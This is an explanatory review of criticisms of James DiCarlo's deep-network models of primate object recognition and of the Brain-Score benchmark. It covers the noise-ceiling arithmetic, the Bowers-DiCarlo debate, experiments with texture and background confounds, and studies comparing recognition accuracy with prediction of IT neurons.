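# Criticisms of James DiCarlo's deep-network models of vision and of Brain-Score

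## What DiCarlo's group claims and how Brain-Score measures it

James DiCarlo is a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies how humans and other primates recognise objects by sight. His group and its collaborators hold that deep neural networks (DNNs), layered programs that learn their connection strengths from data, are the leading models of this ability. They rank these networks on a public benchmark called Brain-Score. Critics argue that predicting the activity of neurons well does not show that a network explains this ability, because the network may still work quite differently from a brain.

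### The ventral stream and the 2014 result

Object recognition in primates depends on the ventral stream, a chain of visual areas that runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Neurons in V1 act roughly as edge detectors, and their joint response changes a lot when an object moves or turns. The joint response in IT indicates what the object is even across large changes of view. DiCarlo's group sets out to explain core object recognition. Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, use the term for recognition after a brief glimpse, despite changes in the object's position, size, pose and background, and in which example of a category appears.

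The case for DNNs as models of this skill rests largely on an experiment from DiCarlo's laboratory. Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014, *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*) recorded from 168 sites in the IT cortex of two macaques while the animals looked at 5,760 images. Each image showed an object from one of eight categories, such as chairs or faces, on an unrelated natural background. The team then generated almost 6,000 small convolutional networks, a type of DNN that applies the same filters across the whole image. They measured each network's recognition, meaning how accurately a simple classifier could sort the images using the network's output. They also measured its neural predictivity, meaning how well a weighted sum of the network's units predicted a neuron's responses to images that the team had not used to fit the weights.

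Networks that recognised objects better also predicted IT neurons better. The correlation between the two measures was 0.55 among 2,016 networks with randomly drawn settings. It rose to 0.78 among 2,043 networks from a search for better recognition, although that search used no neural data. The best recognisers predicted IT as well as networks that the team had selected for predicting IT. Yamins and colleagues then built a larger network that recognised the test objects about as well as a classifier reading the recorded IT neurons. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT (the variation in responses that is not noise), nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below the top was the best match for V4.

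From this the team inferred that the demands of recognition had shaped the visual system. They had fitted only the final weights to neural data. Searching for good recognition within a layered architecture had produced IT-like units at the top and V4-like units in the middle, as one would expect if evolution and development had put a layered brain under the same pressure. An alternative explanation was that anything that sorts the categories correctly would predict IT neurons, since these neurons are partly selective for categories. The team tested this by using the correct category labels as predictors, and the labels did significantly worse than the network.

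That control rules out category information as the full explanation. It does not show that recognition is the cause, because the searches optimised networks only for recognition or IT prediction, not for other visual tasks. The correlation also did not hold later among more accurate networks.

### From recordings to a score

Brain-Score turned the 2014 test into a standard procedure. It began as Martin Schrimpf's doctoral project at MIT, and Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues described the first version in *Brain-Score* in September 2018. The steps below give the procedure for the IT cortex. Steps 1 to 5 describe the 2018 version, and step 6 came later.

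1. Two macaques viewed 2,560 greyscale images, each for a tenth of a second and about 50 times over, while electrodes recorded from IT. A neuron's response to an image is its average firing rate from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the image appears.
2. The software feeds the same images to the network and records the activity of its units. It compresses each layer's activity to 1,000 dimensions to keep the next step manageable.
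3. For each neuron, a regression on one part of the images finds the weighted sum of model units that best reproduces the neuron's responses.
4. With the weights now fixed, the weighted sum predicts the neuron's responses to the remaining images. The software computes the correlation between predicted and recorded responses.
5. The software takes the median correlation over all neurons in the area, repeats the procedure with other divisions of the images, and averages the results.
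6. It corrects this raw score by the noise ceiling, the best score that any model could reach given how much the neurons vary from one repeat to the next.
7. It averages the corrected score with those from the other benchmarks.

The regression helps the model considerably. A high score means that some weighted combination of the network's units reproduces the neurons' responses, even if no single unit behaves like a neuron. In 2018 the team also tried every candidate layer of most networks and reported the best one for each brain area.

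The correction in step 6 was not part of the first version. In 2018 Schrimpf and colleagues averaged the neural scores as raw correlations and gave the ceiling separately: the best network, DenseNet-169, reached about 0.60 on IT against a ceiling of 0.817. Today's software builds the ceiling into the score. The official documentation, Brain-Score's *Benchmarks*, explains only that a model with a raw score of 0.8 under a ceiling of 0.8 should receive a 1, which would hold with or without squaring. The sample output on the code page of Brain-Score settles the matter. There a raw correlation of 0.2255 and a ceiling of 0.8158 give a score of 0.0764, which is the square of their ratio. With *r* for the median correlation and *c* for the ceiling, the formula is:

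score = (*r* / *c*)²

A model with a raw correlation of 0.6 under a ceiling of 0.8 therefore gets 0.75² = 0.5625. Squaring converts a correlation into a share of variance, so the score can be read as about 56% of the variance that could be explained. The division and squaring don't change the order of the models on any one benchmark, but they do change how much each benchmark counts in the overall average.

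### How firm the noise ceiling is

To estimate the ceiling in 2018, the team split the repeated presentations of each image into two halves, correlated a neuron's average responses between the two halves, and adjusted for the smaller number of repeats in each half. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by van Bree and colleagues showing that researchers often treat this split-half figure as the highest possible correlation, when it is a limit on explained variance. In the worked example, if 0.8 is the split-half figure, the highest possible correlation is √0.8, or about 0.89, and the model explained 0.36 / 0.8 = 45% of the explainable variance instead of 56%. The ceiling in Brain-Score's sample output is almost identical to the 2018 split-half value, so the point probably applies to its IT benchmark.

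Maier and colleagues, including Schrimpf, found that the common estimators can set the ceiling too low, which makes corrected scores too high. This happens especially when the response to a stimulus differs systematically between subjects or sessions. The team tested this on brain scans and scalp recordings, not on electrode recordings like those from Brain-Score's monkeys.

In another respect the ceiling may be too demanding. It measures how consistently a neuron responds to repeats of the same image, and Schrimpf and colleagues conceded in 2018 that one model perhaps cannot be expected to predict the neurons of every individual monkey. They had only two monkeys, too few to estimate how much lower a fairer ceiling would be. According to *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025), the similarity between two brains is typically lower than the ceiling calculated from repeats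 within one brain. A model could thus score well below the maximum and still resemble a monkey's IT cortex about as closely as another monkey's does.

### Other measures, and the benchmark in 2026

Regression is one of two common ways to compare a network with a brain. The other, representational similarity analysis (RSA), tests whether pairs of images that evoke similar responses in one system also do so in the other. The researcher tabulates how much each system's responses differ between every pair of images, then correlates the two tables. Yamins and colleagues used both methods in 2014. After fitting their network to the IT neurons, they found that the correlation between its table and the IT table came close to the noise ceiling, and they suggested that much of what the network failed to predict in single neurons might not matter for recognition.

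Brain-Score also covers behaviour. For the 2018 version, 1,472 people saw an image for a tenth of a second and chose which of two objects it had contained. The benchmark measures how closely the images that are hard for the network match those that are hard for people, so a network that never made a mistake would not get full marks. The first overall Brain-Score was the plain average of this measure and the neural scores for V4 and IT. DenseNet-169 came top with an average of 0.549, having scored 0.378 for behaviour, 0.663 for V4 and 0.606 for IT.

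The platform has grown since then. In *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence* (2020), Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues counted six live benchmarks and 23 more in preparation. According to MIT Quest's *Brain-Score* page, by 2026 the platform tests vision and language models on dozens of experimental datasets, and MIT develops it with EPFL, the Swiss university where Schrimpf now works. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) describes the vision leaderboard, which lists separate scores for V1, V2, V4 and IT, along with neural, behavioural and overall averages. The rankings change as people submit new models and benchmarks. DenseNet-169, CORnet-S and ResNet-101 led in 2018. A year later, first place went to CORnet-S, a shallow network with feedback connections and four parts that its designers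 mapped onto brain areas.

Brain-Score still ranks models by their average over all benchmarks because the best model of a domain "should explain all neural and behavioral data", according to its *Integrative Benchmarks* page. In 2020 Schrimpf and colleagues weighted every benchmark equally because any other choice seemed arbitrary, and they hoped that the field would debate the weights. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) examined 80 models with complete results on 69 of the platform's measures and found an average correlation between measures of only 0.198. It also found that, despite the equal weights, behavioural scores accounted for 95.25% of the variance in overall scores and neural predictivity for 33.33% (the two overlap, so they add up to more than 100%). A model's overall rank was therefore a poor guide at that time to how well it predicted neurons.

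### Three claims about the models

DiCarlo's group claims that DNNs predict neural responses, that they are the best models available, and that they share mechanisms with the brain. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others.

Brain-Score directly tests the claim that DNNs predict neural responses, and the evidence for that claim is solid within the limits of the images used. In 2014, models explained just under half of the variance in IT responses, and an October 2022 talk abstract on World Wide's *Brain Score* page still gave a figure of about 50% for a range of brain data. The original neural benchmarks used objects pasted onto unrelated backgrounds, and in 2018 Schrimpf and colleagues themselves called for tests with photographs, distorted images and artistic renderings.

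Whether a model is the best available depends on which models it is compared with. Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019), in *Brain-Like Object Recognition*, called CORnet-S "the current best model of the primate ventral visual stream". To enter Brain-Score, a model must take images as input, consist of parts that approximate biological neurons, and attempt the same tasks as the experimental subjects. Schrimpf and colleagues defend these rules by arguing that a hypothesis about the brain has to be falsifiable. That is reasonable, but the rules exclude any theory that nobody has yet turned into a working network. The differences between models' scores can also be small. In 2018 AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012, scored 0.589 on IT, against 0.606 for the top-ranked model.

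The dispute is mostly about mechanism. Schrimpf and colleagues opened their 2018 paper with the premise that the networks closest to the brain in function will also be closest in mechanism. In 2020 they described each new model in the cycle of testing and improvement as "a closer and closer approximation of the true neural mechanisms". But they also wrote in 2018 that no network had yet captured all the relevant mechanisms, and that a higher score does not reveal why one model beats another. In the 2020 paper they called all existing models "almost surely incorrect in some way".

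The 2020 paper applies the term "neurally mechanistic" to any model built only from artificial neurons and their connections. A DNN therefore counts as mechanistic before anyone compares it with a brain, and whether its mechanism is the brain's remains an open question. The group addresses this question by continuing to add benchmarks, since each one can expose a wrong model, and a network that matched every visual area and every behaviour at once would have few ways left to differ from the brain.

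That reasoning is stronger when the tests are more varied. With only a few sets of images and freely fitted weights, a network could score well by using features that merely occur alongside the ones the brain uses. An average over thousands of mixed images cannot distinguish such a network from one that uses the same features as the brain. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change one property of the images at a time and see whether the network and the brain respond in the same way.

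## Controlled experiments on what the scores reflect, and the exchange between Bowers and DiCarlo

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and twelve co-authors based a critique of the whole approach on this point. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra et al., 2023), they argued that high scores on brain and behavioural benchmarks are weak evidence that DNNs recognise objects as people do. The paper went online in December 2022, and *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed it in 2023 with 29 commentaries and a rejoinder by Bowers's team. DiCarlo and six colleagues wrote one of the commentaries.

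### Prediction without a shared mechanism

Bowers and colleagues contrast controlled experiments with what they call prediction-based experiments. In prediction-based experiments, such as those in Brain-Score, the images differ in many ways at once, and each model gets one score for how well it predicts the responses to all of them.

Their main objection is that one system can predict another perfectly and still work differently. They take an example from Guest and Martin, in which a digital clock predicts the time on a mechanical clock although the two share no internal mechanism. The prediction succeeds because both clocks track the time of day. Similarly, a network and a brain could both track an object's category while relying on different features of the image.

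They also object that an average over images doesn't test a hypothesis. One of Brain-Score's main IT datasets, which Majaj, Hong and colleagues published in 2015, varies the size, position and orientation of objects. The benchmark averages over all three, so the score doesn't show how any of them affects a network or a monkey. Brain-Score even pools the conditions of a controlled experiment in which Geirhos and colleagues compared photographs with line drawings of objects to find out how much shape matters, so the comparison is lost. For the same reason, a low score gives modellers little idea of what to fix.

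Finally, Bowers and colleagues object to Brain-Score's requirement that models take images as input. Irving Biederman's recognition-by-components theory holds that people recognise an object from its simple parts and the relations between them. Hummel and Biederman implemented the theory in a neural network called JIM, which recognises line drawings. JIM explains several findings about human vision, but it has no Brain-Score. Bowers and colleagues consider the label "best model" meaningless because Brain-Score excludes the main rivals.

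### A worked example with texture and shape

Imagine a neuron that responds only to shape. It fires 20 times a second for anything shaped like a cat and 5 times a second for anything shaped like an elephant. The model has a single unit that detects only texture, with a value of 1 for fur and 0 for wrinkled skin. In ordinary photographs cats have fur and elephants have wrinkled skin, so the regression arrives at this formula:

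predicted rate = 5 + 15 × (value of the fur unit)

The formula predicts the neuron perfectly for any number of new photographs. It fails only when an experimenter separates texture from shape:

| Image | Neuron's rate | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Cat shape, fur | 20 | 20 |
| Elephant shape, wrinkled skin | 5 | 5 |
| Cat shape, wrinkled skin | 20 | 5 |
| Elephant shape, fur | 5 | 20 |

The correlation is 1 for the two ordinary kinds of image, −1 for the two mixed kinds, and 0 for all four kinds in equal numbers. More generally, if a share *m* of the images has matching shape and texture, and both shapes are equally common among matching and mixed images, the correlation is 2*m* − 1. A test set with 5% mixed images would give a correlation of 0.9 and, after squaring, a score of 0.81. A few revealing images change an average only slightly, so the experimenter has to score them separately.

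Geirhos and colleagues made images of this kind in 2019, including a cat with an elephant's skin. People classify it as a cat, while networks trained on ordinary photographs tend to classify it as an elephant. Bowers and colleagues say that CORnet-S, which its designers called the best current model of the ventral stream, also classifies mostly by texture.

### Planted pixels

Two of Bowers's co-authors, Malhotra and Dujmović, led tests of whether such a mismatch can produce good scores with real recordings. Malhotra and colleagues first added pixels to photographs in positions that revealed the category. Networks learned to classify the photographs by these pixels instead of the objects, even when people could hardly see the pixels.

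Dujmović and colleagues then trained networks on the Majaj images after adding to each a patch of pixels whose position revealed the image's category. They used RSA to compare these networks with IT in macaques that had seen the images without patches. When the distances between patches mirrored the distances between categories in IT, the networks matched IT about as well as networks trained on ImageNet and then on the unaltered images. With other patch arrangements, the networks matched IT less well.

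This proves that a network can get a high RSA score while using a feature that no monkey uses. It doesn't show how often that happens, because the experimenters used the IT data to choose an arrangement that would raise the score. Natural images contain no such patches, although they contain textures that correlate with shapes.

Bowers and colleagues also reported unpublished results for neural predictivity, the measure that Brain-Score uses. The pixel-trained networks predicted much more of the IT response when the images contained the patch, and the patch's location made no difference. This is probably because the patch indicates the image's category, which accounts for part of the IT response. The 2014 test with category labels showed that category does not account for all of the response that a network can predict.

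### Swapped backgrounds

Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, ran a more direct test with unaltered photographs from the Majaj dataset, which shows the same object in the same pose on several backgrounds. They fitted the regression with Brain-Score's own code and tested four networks on 168 pairs of images. In the control condition, the network received the same image the monkey had seen. In the swap condition, it received the same object from the same viewpoint on a different background.

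The swap cut the explained variance by more than half. Malhotra and Bowers conclude that much of the score comes from features outside the object, although Brain-Score presents it as a measure of core object recognition. They add that the rest of the score may not reflect object recognition either, because the object's texture stayed the same.

Their conclusion about the score is sound, but the experiment is weaker evidence that the networks differ from IT. If IT neurons respond to backgrounds, even an exact copy of a monkey's IT would predict them less well after a swap. The missing comparison is to use one monkey's neurons to predict another's, with the same swaps. If accuracy fell much less than it did for the networks, the networks would be relying on backgrounds more than IT does.

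### Shared textures

Studies of texture suggest that part of the match between networks and brains is real but concerns the wrong property. For *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures* (2024), Loke, Soerensen and colleagues used electroencephalography (EEG) to record electrical activity from the scalps of 57 people as they viewed 200 photographs. The participants also saw a version of each photograph that kept the textures but contained no recognisable object, and a version with only the object. The researchers compared the recordings with five kinds of network.

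Network features computed from the texture versions predicted people's EEG responses to the original photographs almost as well as features computed from the photographs. The match was closest when both the people and the networks received the texture versions. Loke and colleagues infer that the networks predict brain activity largely because networks and brains are both sensitive to texture. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (August 2026) draws the same conclusion and challenges the common view that good predictions indicate shared computations for recognising objects.

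In the worked example the neuron ignored texture, but here the brain's signals carry information about it. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* reports something similar for IT neurons recorded in individual macaques, which viewed new objects whose shape, texture and pose varied independently. If this is right, a texture-based network does capture something true about the ventral stream. That still wouldn't explain how people recognise objects mainly by shape.

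The EEG study has two weaknesses as evidence about Brain-Score. First, Loke and colleagues generated their texture images with VGG-19, a DNN, so the images preserve the kind of statistics that such networks compute. Second, EEG pools activity from large parts of the brain. *Scene segmentation processes drive EEG-DCNN alignment* concludes that these signals mainly reflect how the brain parses a scene and contain less information about particular objects, so the result may not apply to IT neurons.

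### Thin data and missing psychology

Bowers and colleagues also had practical complaints. In 2022 the IT ranking rested on five studies with three monkeys in total and two very similar sets of images. Brain-Score's two V1 benchmarks ranked models differently, with a correlation of only 0.42. One version of the network MobileNet was in the top ten on one and outside the top 110 on the other.

The data have since become more varied, and in 2024 Malhotra and Bowers described two of the four IT datasets as more naturalistic. Agreement between benchmarks was still low in that year's comparison of Brain-Score's measures, although it covered behaviour as well as neurons.

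The article's most sweeping charge is that DNNs "account for almost no findings reported in psychology". One example is that people recognise silhouettes by their overall shape, so a jagged outline barely affects recognition, but rearranging the parts impairs it. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) found that networks instead recognised silhouettes with rearranged parts better than those with jagged outlines.

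Another example is uncrowding, which standard DNNs don't reproduce. People judge whether the upper of two vertical lines lies slightly to the left or right of the lower one. A square around the lines makes this harder, but adding more squares beside the first makes it easier again, apparently because the visual system groups the squares together and treats the lines separately. LAMINART, a model from Stephen Grossberg's group that includes a grouping process, reproduces part of the effect.

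Newer networks have not closed the gap with people in shape perception. In September 2026 *iScience* published a study led by Biyu He of New York University. Voss (2026) reports in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* that the study tested more than 200 networks, and all did worse than people when only an object's overall shape was available. The failure may be a matter of degree, however, since *When Models See Wholes*, by Doshi, Fel and colleagues, offers an account of how some vision models come to process shapes as wholes.

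Kar (2026), in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object position*, applied the method of a psychological experiment to IT. After prolonged exposure to motion, people see an object in a slightly different place although the image is the same. The position signal in macaque IT shifted in the same way. Feedforward, recurrent and video networks all encoded the object's position accurately, but none showed the shift. Kar produced similar shifts by changing the networks' features according to the adaptation measured in IT, a specific change that could not have been identified from a shortfall in explained variance.

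### The reply by DiCarlo and colleagues

DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) replied in *Let's move forward* that Bowers's team had disputed the leading models without offering a better one. They agreed that no current DNN is a perfect model of human vision. But they argued that it is fair to call DNNs the best models as long as there is no alternative, especially since some of them predict moderately well both neural responses at several stages of the ventral stream and difficult patterns of behaviour. Schrimpf was a co-author, as was Matthias Bethge, who had helped discover the texture bias.

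They think a theory of vision must be image-computable, meaning that it yields a model that takes any image as input and produces a response. Vision works on images, and the experiments that Bowers and colleagues recommend also manipulate pixels. A separate model for each illusion or effect tends to cover "a near-zero fraction of image space", and they doubt that a collection of such models will ever add up to a general theory.

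They also saw no conflict between benchmarks and psychology. Any pattern of behaviour in the target article should be convertible into a Brain-Score benchmark, and they reported progress on six of the studies it cites:

- They had built a benchmark from a 2022 experiment by Baker and Elder on configural shape, the way the parts of an object fit together as a whole. Some networks scored within the noise ceiling of the human data.
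- Two studies had tested networks without human participants, so in their view these gave no evidence of a difference from people.
- Three studies had measured things such as reaction times, for which networks have no standard way to make predictions.

The last two points help DiCarlo's case less than the first. One of the studies without human participants trained networks to sort about a million images of random noise into 1,000 arbitrary categories. Even without testing people, we can reasonably doubt that they could do this. And a model that cannot yet make predictions about reaction times doesn't explain them, even if the obstacle is temporary.

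### The rejoinder

In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues correctly answered that DiCarlo's team had not addressed confounds at all. The team had defended public benchmarks and image-computable models and argued that there was no better alternative, but none of this helps to distinguish a network that uses the brain's features from one that uses features correlated with them. More data of the same kind would not help either if texture and shape were also correlated in the new images.

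Bowers and colleagues denied that they wanted to abandon DNNs or public benchmarks. They were building their own open test suite, MindSet, which tests image-computable networks in controlled psychological experiments, each with a specific hypothesis. They also named alternative models, which DiCarlo's team had said were missing. These included JIM, Grossberg's models of learning and perceptual illusions, and networks by Dileep George and colleagues that can read distorted text.

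The best model depends on the task. None of these alternatives can match DNNs at predicting responses to arbitrary photographs, and DiCarlo and colleagues are right that a general theory of vision will eventually have to predict these responses. But a model that handles only line drawings can still better explain how people use the relations between parts. Bowers and colleagues also overreach at times. In their rejoinder, they acknowledge networks that reproduce human illusions of gloss, and others that are sensitive to many of the shape features in Biederman's theory.

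The two teams disagreed about the Baker and Elder test. Bowers and colleagues noted that VGG-19, ResNet-50, CORnet and a vision transformer had all failed the original experiment. Baker and Elder had written that people "rely profoundly on configural cues, networks do not". DiCarlo and colleagues did not name the networks that had reached the ceiling or give their scores, so both reports could be true of different networks. The reports could also reflect different measures, since a network may match people's overall accuracy but, unlike people, not lose accuracy when the configuration changes. Bowers and colleagues therefore welcomed the new benchmark on the condition that it score the effect of changing the configuration.

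By the end of 2023, Brain-Score included at least one experiment from its critics' list, a test of behaviour. In 2024, Malhotra and Bowers found that the platform still averaged over all images in each of its IT datasets, and they called for experimental versions of the benchmark.

### Prediction and explanation

Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), another group of commentators, took a middle position. They regard DNNs as a language for stating hypotheses about the brain, so the failure of one network refutes only that network. They argued that a good model should pass two kinds of test. Controlled experiments can answer precise questions but may miss what makes vision hard in natural conditions. Tests on large sets of natural images capture that difficulty but may not distinguish between mechanisms. Bowers and colleagues replied that experiments with natural images also need controlled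 manipulations, which is compatible with requiring both kinds of test.

Neuroscientists still disagree about how far prediction leads to explanation, and the question now extends well beyond vision. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on networks trained directly on large amounts of brain data. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink have released or started building such models this year. In November, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will also help to explain it. A network trained on brain recordings has even more opportunity than DiCarlo's networks to exploit incidental correlations with them, so it needs controlled tests at least as much.

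Very different networks predict the brain about equally well. Bowers and colleagues take this as a sign that the measure cannot tell good models from bad ones. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, discusses a hypothesis that would explain it more favourably, which is that networks trained on large and varied data converge on the same representations, and that the brain may have arrived at them too. Similar scores would then reflect a real similarity between the networks and the brain. Mineault treats convergence as the default and looks for the places where brains and networks diverge.

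## Comparisons across many models: recognition accuracy against prediction of IT neurons

If networks converge on the brain's representations as they improve, more accurate networks should also predict IT neurons better. Researchers test this by plotting many networks' neural predictivity against their ImageNet accuracy, the share of test photographs that a network assigns to the correct one of 1,000 categories.

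The 2014 correlation between recognition and prediction came from small networks. In 2018 Schrimpf and colleagues tested much more accurate networks and found that ImageNet accuracy still correlated with Brain-Score. But the correlation weakened at about 70% accuracy, and they suggested that further progress would need guidance from neuroscience. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues cite the 2018 paper for an overall correlation of 0.92 between ImageNet accuracy and prediction of IT, then examine whether the relationship holds for newer networks.

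### The trade-off in 104 and then 135 models

The team, led from Brown University, first took the scores of 104 networks from the Brain-Score website. The site had three IT datasets, recorded while monkeys viewed greyscale versions of rendered objects and natural images. On all three, prediction of IT worsened as ImageNet accuracy rose.

Those datasets give one response per neuron for a whole image, so a poor prediction doesn't reveal which part of the image the network handled differently. The team therefore turned to recordings that Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone had published in 2020, which map each neuron's response across a photograph:

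1. A monkey looks at a red dot in the centre of the screen while a colour photograph appears for 200 milliseconds.
2. The photograph appears in a different position each time, so that a different part of it falls on the small region of the visual field that drives the neurons.
3. The positions form a grid, 16 × 16 for one monkey and 7 × 7 for the other.
4. The average responses at all positions make a heat map of the parts of the photograph that excite the neuron.

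Each monkey saw its own set of 14 photographs, and the electrodes recorded 95 neurons in total. Linsley and colleagues divided each network's output into matching patches, fitted a regression as Brain-Score does, and used it to predict the heat map of a photograph left out of the fitting.

The 135 networks tested this way included convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Some had learned without category labels, and some had trained on images altered to fool them (adversarial training). The trade-off appeared in both monkeys and for every type of network.

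The heat maps suggested a reason. The IT neurons responded strongly to faces, to other objects and to surroundings that usually go with a face, but the best-fitting units of ResNetv2-152x4, a network with 84.9% ImageNet accuracy, responded strongly to the background. This fits the results of the later experiment in which Malhotra and Bowers swapped backgrounds.

Accurate networks are unlikely to have done badly on Brain-Score's images only because these look unlike the photographs in ImageNet, since the trade-off also appeared with the 28 new photographs, which look more like ImageNet's. A classifier could tell images in the main Brain-Score dataset from ImageNet photographs 98.7% of the time. For the new photographs it managed only 56.5%, which was no better than chance.

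### How strong the evidence for a decline is

Twenty-eight photographs are very few, and the neurons came from face patches, small areas of IT that respond strongly to faces. ImageNet has no category for faces, although many of its photographs contain them. Linsley and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the results, but point out that the three Brain-Score datasets, which cover object-selective neurons, show the same trade-off. This is a good answer, but it means that the evidence for a general trend comes mainly from Brain-Score, and the new recordings are more useful for explaining the trade-off.

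The noise ceiling is also unusual. The monkeys did not see the same part of a photograph repeatedly, so the team used each neuron's highest correlation with another neuron as its ceiling. This could make all the scores too high or too low, but it is unlikely to favour less accurate networks.

A more serious problem is that the team drew the trend along the Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and prediction of IT. A front with more than one network always slopes downwards, even if accuracy and prediction are unrelated, because it excludes any network that is worse than another on both. Evidence of a decline would have to come from the whole group of accurate networks, or from how far the most accurate ones fall below the best predictors.

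One of the paper's examples looks more like a plateau than a decline. ConvNeXt tiny, with 74.3% ImageNet accuracy, predicted the IT neurons as well as ResNetv2-152x4 did with 84.9%.

### The neural harmonizer

Linsley and colleagues suspected that the problem lay more in the networks' training than in their architecture. They tested this with the neural harmonizer, a method that trains a network to rely more on the image regions that people consider important. The human data come from ClickMe, an online game in which players highlight the parts of a photograph that reveal what the object is.

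Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, give the example of a photograph of a hare. Players highlighted almost nothing but the animal's head, while a vision transformer relied on background features such as the grass. Ordinary training does not correct this as long as the network gets the category right. The harmonizer adds a penalty:

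loss = classification error + λ × (mismatch between the network's map and the human map)

The network's map shows how strongly a slight change to each pixel would affect its decision. Before comparing this map with the human one, the software puts both on a common scale and sets negative values to zero. It then adds up the differences at several levels of blur. The number λ sets how much this mismatch counts relative to classification. About 200,000 ImageNet photographs had human maps, and the network trained on the rest for classification alone. The formula also includes a standard penalty on large connection strengths.

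The team harmonized six networks of different designs. On average, these predicted the neurons significantly better than the best of the ordinary networks, in both monkeys and both face patches. The team also analysed which features drove the predictions. These were mostly parts of faces, arms and heads for a harmonized ResNet-50, while background and oriented edges were among the most important for an ordinary ResNet-50.

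This is good evidence that training matters, since the gain didn't require a new architecture. But the harmonized networks had ImageNet accuracies between 69% and 79%, so it's unclear whether the gain would hold at 85% or 90%. The choice of neurons may also have increased the gain. Linsley and Serre report that ClickMe players identified animals by their faces, so the harmonizer trains networks to attend to faces, and the test used neurons from face patches. A gain on neurons selective for other objects would be more convincing. Even the harmonized networks explained only 50–60% of the variance in the neurons' responses.

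In a commentary on the critique by Bowers's team, Linsley and Serre agreed that networks and people often use different features, and added that the gap was growing as networks became more accurate. Unlike Bowers's team, they attributed this to training data and objectives. They also agreed with DiCarlo that DNNs had no viable alternative at the time.

### The turning point near 70%

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, updated the comparison with newer networks. On the main Brain-Score dataset, prediction of IT improved up to about 70% ImageNet accuracy, where networks explained roughly half of the variance, and declined at higher accuracies. This turning point is close to the one in the 2018 warning.

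The team also tested hundreds of networks from a public library called TIMM. People submit models to Brain-Score under pseudonyms, often with little information about their training. TIMM's models, by contrast, have standard implementations and are all fine-tuned on ImageNet. The team measured accuracy on a version of ImageNet that accepts several correct labels per photograph and has human results. On this test, 111 networks, about 30%, performed at a human level, and four did better than people.

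All four belonged to the EVA family. One of them, EVA-02 from 2023, matched IT only as well as MobileNetV3 from 2019. The turning point in this analysis was TResNet, a speed-optimised version of an older design. The paper is inconsistent about which recordings it used here. A figure caption names the heat-map recordings, while the main text cites the older Brain-Score dataset.

A further analysis is more consistent with a plateau than with a steady decline. The team split the networks by accuracy, with TResNet as the dividing point, and looked for properties that explained how well each group matched IT. ImageNet accuracy and the amount of training data both explained the match in the less accurate group, but no design choice, including size, architecture and variety of training data, explained it in the more accurate group. If something about scaling up were steadily making networks less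 like IT, one would expect at least one of these properties to explain the match there too. The abstract describes the match with primates as "plateauing—and in some cases worsening".

### The scaling studies from Schrimpf's group

TIMM networks differ in many ways, so a comparison among them cannot isolate the effect of accuracy or size. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) avoided this problem by training over 600 networks themselves. They varied the architecture, the size and the number of training images, from one image per category to the full dataset. They measured how well each network matched V1, V2, V4, IT and behaviour on Brain-Score's benchmarks.

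The two curves they fitted to the results have different limits. *C* is the computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations:

neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 × *C*^(−0.16)

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 × *C*^(−0.06)

According to these formulas, going from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations raises the neural score from 0.35 to 0.42 and the behavioural score from 0.19 to 0.39. Another hundredfold increase would add only 0.03 to the neural score, which the formulas cap at 0.48, while the behavioural score would keep rising towards 1. Gokce and Schrimpf conclude that larger networks of the current kind may match human behaviour on core object recognition but will not yield better models of the ventral stream. Networks trained without labels levelled off too.

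In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) extended the analysis to eight datasets, including electrode recordings from macaques and brain scans, EEG and magnetic recordings from people. Neural scores levelled off in every type of recording, so the plateau is unlikely to be a quirk of one set of monkey data. The study is a weaker check on the choice of models, because the team fitted the curves to the same 600 networks and tested them on only 12 larger public ones.

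### Plateau or decline

The scaling studies cannot be used to tell whether prediction of IT neurons gets worse among the most accurate networks. Their formula can only rise towards a limit, so a mild decline would look like a plateau. Gokce and colleagues also correlated accuracy with the average neural score for networks above 40% accuracy and found a clear positive relationship, with a correlation of 0.67 for the 142 networks trained on ImageNet. But Linsley and colleagues describe a turning point at 70%, and a rise between 40% and 70% could hide a fall above 70%.

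Their scores for individual networks are more informative. These are correlations corrected for noise, without the squaring that Brain-Score applies:

| Network | Main Brain-Score images (macaque V4 and IT) | Newer photographs (macaque V1, V4 and IT) | Average of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.719 | 0.753 | 0.501 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.725 | 0.794 | 0.523 |
| ResNet-152, adversarially trained | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.539 |
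| ConvNeXt-XXL CLIP | 0.720 | 0.772 | 0.531 |
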